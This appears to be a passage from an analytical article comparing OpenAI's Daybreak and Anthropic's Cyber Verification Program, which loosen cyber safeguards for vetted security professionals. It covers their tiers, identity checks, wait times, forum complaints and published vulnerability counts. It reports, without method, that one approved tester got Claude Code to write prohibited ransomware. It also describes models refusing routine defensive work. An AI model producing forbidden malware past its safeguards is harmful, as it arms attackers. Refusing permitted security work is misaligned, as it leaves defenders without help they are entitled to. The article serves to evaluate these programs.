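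In April OpenAI added higher tiers with a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less and could help members examine compiled programs without the source code. By May there were three tiers. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5 with ordinary verified access would write an exploit for a published flaw, but it declined to run the exploit against a live website and offered to check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for the most permissive tier, built the attack and tried it on a test server. The prompt didn't show either model who owned the website, so OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the account holder.

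OpenAI reorganised the program in August into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the system-level guardrails from general-purpose models, and Red adds access to specialised models. The change also addressed a complaint from researchers who still met refusals after passing the stricter checks. On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and its replacement completed 95.0%.

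Blue has since become less useful because it doesn't relax the safeguards on the newest models. According to OpenAI, by late November Blue members got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards unless the organisation had Red access. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but individuals can't apply for Red, and only a few have it as an exception.

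An independent researcher who passes every check therefore has to choose between the newest model with default safeguards and an older one with looser safeguards. In the worked example, if the older model lowered the value of a completed task from 10 to 9, verified access would be worth 7.11 per task, barely more than the uncensored model's 7.00. She can do somewhat better by using the newest model until it blocks her and then switching. But a provider that keeps its loosest safeguards for older models gives up some of the quality that is its main advantage over a free download.

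#### What an individual has to do

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by text message. They also need at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or phone. Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. The identity check comes after these steps, and passing it doesn't guarantee approval.

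Organisations apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work and capabilities. Those that want GPT-6 Cyber need separate approval and must send their requests from approved internet addresses.

Members may not use Daybreak to serve customers. Security companies that want to build it into a product must go through a separate partner program, in which OpenAI's engineers help with the safeguards and controls. The content delivery company Akamai is a member.

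### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program combines two older ones. One of them, Project Glasswing, began on April 7, 2026, and gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). About 50 organisations took part at first, according to the news site CyberScoop, and Anthropic added about 150 more in 15 countries in June.

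Organisations outside Glasswing could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which started later in April with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. It had a single level and loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, but it didn't include Mythos. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intended to use the program to bring Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations.

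On October 6, Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers. All three include Mythos but differ in what members may do with it. The following terms come from Anthropic's help page as of early December.

*Defense Access* covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether suspected flaws are real. The hospital analyst's request would fall under this programme. Organisations and individuals can apply. An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work.

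*Red Team Access* adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development, but only for organisations, with up to 75 users in each. An established testing firm needs one public credential. A recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue, the standard public record of software vulnerabilities, is enough. A smaller firm without such a credential must show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. The two-tester minimum rules out this second route for a consultant who works alone, even a highly experienced one.

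*Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft software and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Glasswing members move into this tier.

#### How long applicants wait

When the new program opened, Anthropic aimed to send applicants a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. By early December, its target for Defense Access was two days. For Red Team Access it was two weeks, but Anthropic warned that reviews were taking longer because of high demand. It has no target for Specialized Access. Someone who applies for a higher tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

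#### Security and data retention

Higher tiers require stricter account security. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys (the credentials that programs use to reach the model) every seven days. From December 15, it must also use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices the organisation controls and limits on outbound network traffic.

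These rules make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account, one of the two ways accounts were misused in the invented ledger. A bank probably meets most of them already, but meeting them could take a ten-person security firm more work than the application itself.

Anthropic also keeps members' data, with the exemptions described earlier. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can join only if they already have an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic requires by default. Before October, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an organisation that normally kept no data could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on and use the program there. This limited retention to the security work, which may be the work the organisation most wants to keep private.

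#### Who doesn't qualify

Anthropic may turn an organisation away because, for example, its main business isn't defence or a government could compel it to share its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. Some people with lawful reasons to use altered models, such as police simulating an attack, may therefore have trouble getting access, as might an exploit trader like Crowdfense.

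Anthropic has widened the separate approvals for firms that serve customers. In October it accepted applications only for managed services, in which a firm's own staff operate the model and the customer receives finished work. By December it also accepted applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output.

### The two programs compared

This table gives the terms as of late November and early December 2026.

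| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults and organisations for Blue; organisations for Red | Individuals and organisations for Defense; organisations for the other tiers |
| Evidence required | Identity check and physical security key for individuals; details of security work for organisations | Photo ID and a description of the work; credentials or test reports for Red Team |
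| Waiting time | No target on the help page | Two days for Defense; two weeks or more for Red Team |
| Privacy cost | Identity documents; approval doesn't include zero data retention | Identity documents; data retention, with some exemptions |
| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals on older models (Blue) or on newer and specialised ones (Red) | Fewer refusals on the newest Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, within limits set by tier |
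| Who is left out | Individuals who need the newest models; customer-facing uses, except through partners | Individuals who do offensive work; users of free plans; products that customers can prompt |

Anthropic's offer appears better for someone working alone, because its lowest tier includes the company's strongest models, while OpenAI's lowest tier covers only its older ones. But Anthropic's tiers restrict the kind of work users can do more than the models they can use, so access to its newest model doesn't help an individual who wants to develop exploits.

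### From a first block to approved work

Several people have described parts of the process of going through one of these programs, and together their accounts cover most of it. No single published account follows an independent bug hunter (someone who looks for flaws in companies' software for rewards) from start to finish.

People usually apply for verified access after a model blocks routine work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for Git hooks, which are scripts that run when a programmer saves or shares code. The tool refused and linked to the application form. Helton applied and got approval a few days later.

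The writer at AppSec Santa applied for verified access in May, as a one-person research practice, after Claude Code had blocked their question about a worm. The form was free and asked about the applicant's defensive work. The writer cited a published article on the worm, submitted the form at noon and had approval at 3:27 pm. When the writer asked the same question again, the model explained which secrets the worm collected, how it sent them out and which AI tools it looked for.

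This is about as well as verified access can work. The process took an afternoon and cost nothing beyond the existing subscription, and the writer went from getting no answer to getting everything they had asked for. But both accounts describe the older program, which had one level and, in Helton's view, didn't check applicants very thoroughly. The AppSec Santa writer could also point to published work, which someone just starting out as a bug hunter wouldn't have.

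#### The same step at OpenAI

Yasser Alenezi is a certified bug bounty hunter who works only on targets he has permission to test. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, he says he tried about ten times to verify himself with his ID card and passport, but the process kept failing and restarting. He lives in Saudi Arabia, which OpenAI lists as a supported country. A user in South Korea reported more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national ID card, after which the system wouldn't let him start. Another user had trouble on Windows and Android but verified easily on an iPhone.

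In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a Russian citizen born in Estonia describes buying a security key for €94 and then finding that the system couldn't read an Estonian residence permit. The applicant had also paid for the plan, and an earlier identity check would have prevented both expenses.

OpenAI's staff told one applicant who failed verification, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the program allowed no retries or appeals. The applicant worked in security at a large company and had got into Anthropic's program instantly. A teammate had got into OpenAI's after a few tries. OpenAI has said that clear, objective criteria should decide who gets access. An automated check may well apply such criteria, but applicants can't tell if nobody explains the result.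 Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after a week.

Forum threads show what happens to some people when verification fails, but they can't show how often it fails, because people whose verification worked had little reason to post.

#### When rejection is likely

The earlier calculations assumed that anyone who applied would get in. Suppose instead that the user has 50 tasks left and that applying costs her 100 units of friction whether or not OpenAI or Anthropic approves her. That is 2 units per task. Approval would raise the value of each task by 2.38, the difference it makes to refusals. If the chance of approval is p, applying is worth it only when

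2.38p > 2

or when p is above about 84%. Otherwise she should stay with default access. With 200 tasks left, the friction comes to 0.5 per task, so a 21% chance would be enough to make applying better than staying put. (These are the same invented units as before.) Occasional users will therefore put up with much less uncertainty than full-time professionals, and neither company has told them what their chances are.

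#### Losing access after approval

Approval can also end. In the thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, the original poster passed OpenAI's check, then lost access in July after letting a paid plan lapse. OpenAI emailed the user an invitation to subscribe again and reapply. The user did so with the same documents but couldn't pass the check again.

Others lost access through OpenAI's mistake. OpenAI wrote in a reply in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told people to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. One user had already cancelled a subscription over the problem.

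At least three people in the other thread wrote that they had moved to Claude, where Anthropic had approved them or the process was easier. None mentioned an open-weight or uncensored model. Their move to another hosted model fits the comparison with iTunes, though three is a very small number and people who use uncensored or open-weight models might not say so on OpenAI's forum. Convenience affected which company these users paid.

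### Blocks that remain after approval

Both companies exclude some activities from every tier. Anthropic's list includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. An approval email Anthropic sent in September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), also listed command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct compromised computers. Professional red teams build the same infrastructure to imitate real attackers, so that limit would have blocked some legitimate work under the older program.

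The email also limited approval to the uses the applicant had described and to one account for the organisation. A bug hunter's next target is hard to predict, so a narrow description could leave new work uncovered, but a broad one might look suspicious to a reviewer.

Some approved users still lack access because nobody has switched it on. In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, Daybreak is off by default, and each user has to turn it on before making a request. In larger organisations on Anthropic's plans, an administrator first has to assign the program to particular roles or workspaces. Anthropic counts every administrator of an API organisation towards the user limit in its upper two tiers. If the organisation exceeds that limit, every workspace loses access until the organisation is back under it, which a team could easily discover in the middle of an incident.

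Other blocks are mistakes. Anthropic warns members that they may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. OpenAI asks members to contact support if it blocks a clearly defensive request, and to include the exact message, the time and a description of the task. These reports may eventually improve the classifier, but they won't help someone who needs an answer right away.

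People who use Claude through another company's software have also had trouble applying for access. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a team building security software reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable for them. Anthropic told them on its form to apply through Cursor, which had no application process yet and planned to offer one to enterprise customers first. Anthropic now lets people apply for its two lower tiers through other companies' platforms, if the platform supports the program.

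Safeguards can also allow too much. After his approval in April, Helton got Claude Code to write ransomware, which the program still prohibited. He called the controls "more of a suggestion" than a hard limit. He was one tester using an older model, and he doesn't say whether the code would have been useful to a criminal. But his experience suggests that loosening a classifier for dual-use work may also let through some of what the provider still wants to block. An approved member who turns malicious, or someone who steals a member's account, might then get more help than the terms imply.

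### Access without the checks

According to Axios, Zhipu AI's security partners got GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else but could use it only in controlled environments during that time. Anyone could then download the same model without applying. An independent bug hunter only had to wait those two weeks, which is no longer than Anthropic's target wait for Red Team Access.

Zhipu AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Anthropic started a similar free service, called OSS Scanner, in October. Volunteer maintainers who want a list of flaws can get much of the benefit of a powerful model this way without applying for looser safeguards. A researcher who wants to explore her own idea still needs access to the model itself.

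Approval under the Cyber Verification Program doesn't change Anthropic's biology safeguards, so a virologist at an approved company meets the same blocks as before. Anthropic does refer teams with blocked biology work to its verification programs, but a program for biologists would probably have to rely on different evidence. A bug hunter can point to flaws that software makers have publicly confirmed, while a toxicologist has no equally simple public record of harmless intent and would probably need a university or an employer to vouch for her. Mistakes in biology could also be harder to undo, since companies can patch software much faster than anyone can develop a vaccine.

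### Published results

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 vulnerabilities have so far been rated critical or high severity.

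Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, because the survey covered a limited number of partners. That may be right, but partners with a lot to report may have been more willing to answer.

OpenAI's figures are harder to connect to its access program. By April, its scanning product, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. Fixing flaws protects people in a way that finding them doesn't, but customers could use the product without joining Trusted Access. OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system and two in Chrome that together could have defeated one of the browser's defences.

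The one account from a member comes from Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, who said that the less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had finished in under a day some work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that quotation in its announcement, so it is unlikely to be typical.

These results show that powerful models are useful to defenders, but they aren't evidence that verified access draws users away from uncensored models. Glasswing's members included Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which were very unlikely to download an altered 8-billion-parameter model if Anthropic turned them away. No competitor offered them Mythos Preview, so the number of flaws found probably had more to do with the model's ability than with its looser safeguards.

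Neither company has published the other figures that would help most:

| Outcome | What the companies have published |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June; OpenAI's plan for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but no count of members |
| Approval rate | Nothing |
| Refusals before and after approval | OpenAI's tests of its models; nothing on members' own requests |
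| Misuse by approved users | Nothing |
| Members who stopped using open-weight or uncensored models | Nothing |

OpenAI's tests don't show how approval changes refusals for actual members, because the company wrote the test requests itself. A member whose work resembles those requests might see far fewer refusals with Red, while one who mostly reads logs might see no change. Comparing how often each member's requests were blocked in the month before approval and the month after would be much more informative, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have the data.

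No outside researcher has measured displacement among members either. It wouldn't be very hard. The provider could ask on the application form which models a person used for blocked work, then ask again six months later. Members might give the answer they think the provider wants to hear, so it would be better if someone else ran the survey.

The answers would also need a comparison group, since people may change models for many reasons. The delays in Anthropic's Red Team reviews could provide one. Applicants still waiting are presumably similar to those Anthropic has just approved, so if the approved ones give up their open-weight models and the others don't, approval is the likely cause. OpenAI accidentally created another comparison group when it removed some individual Blue accounts, and it could ask those people what they used instead. This comparison would be less reliable if the error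 mainly affected people whom OpenAI shouldn't have approved.
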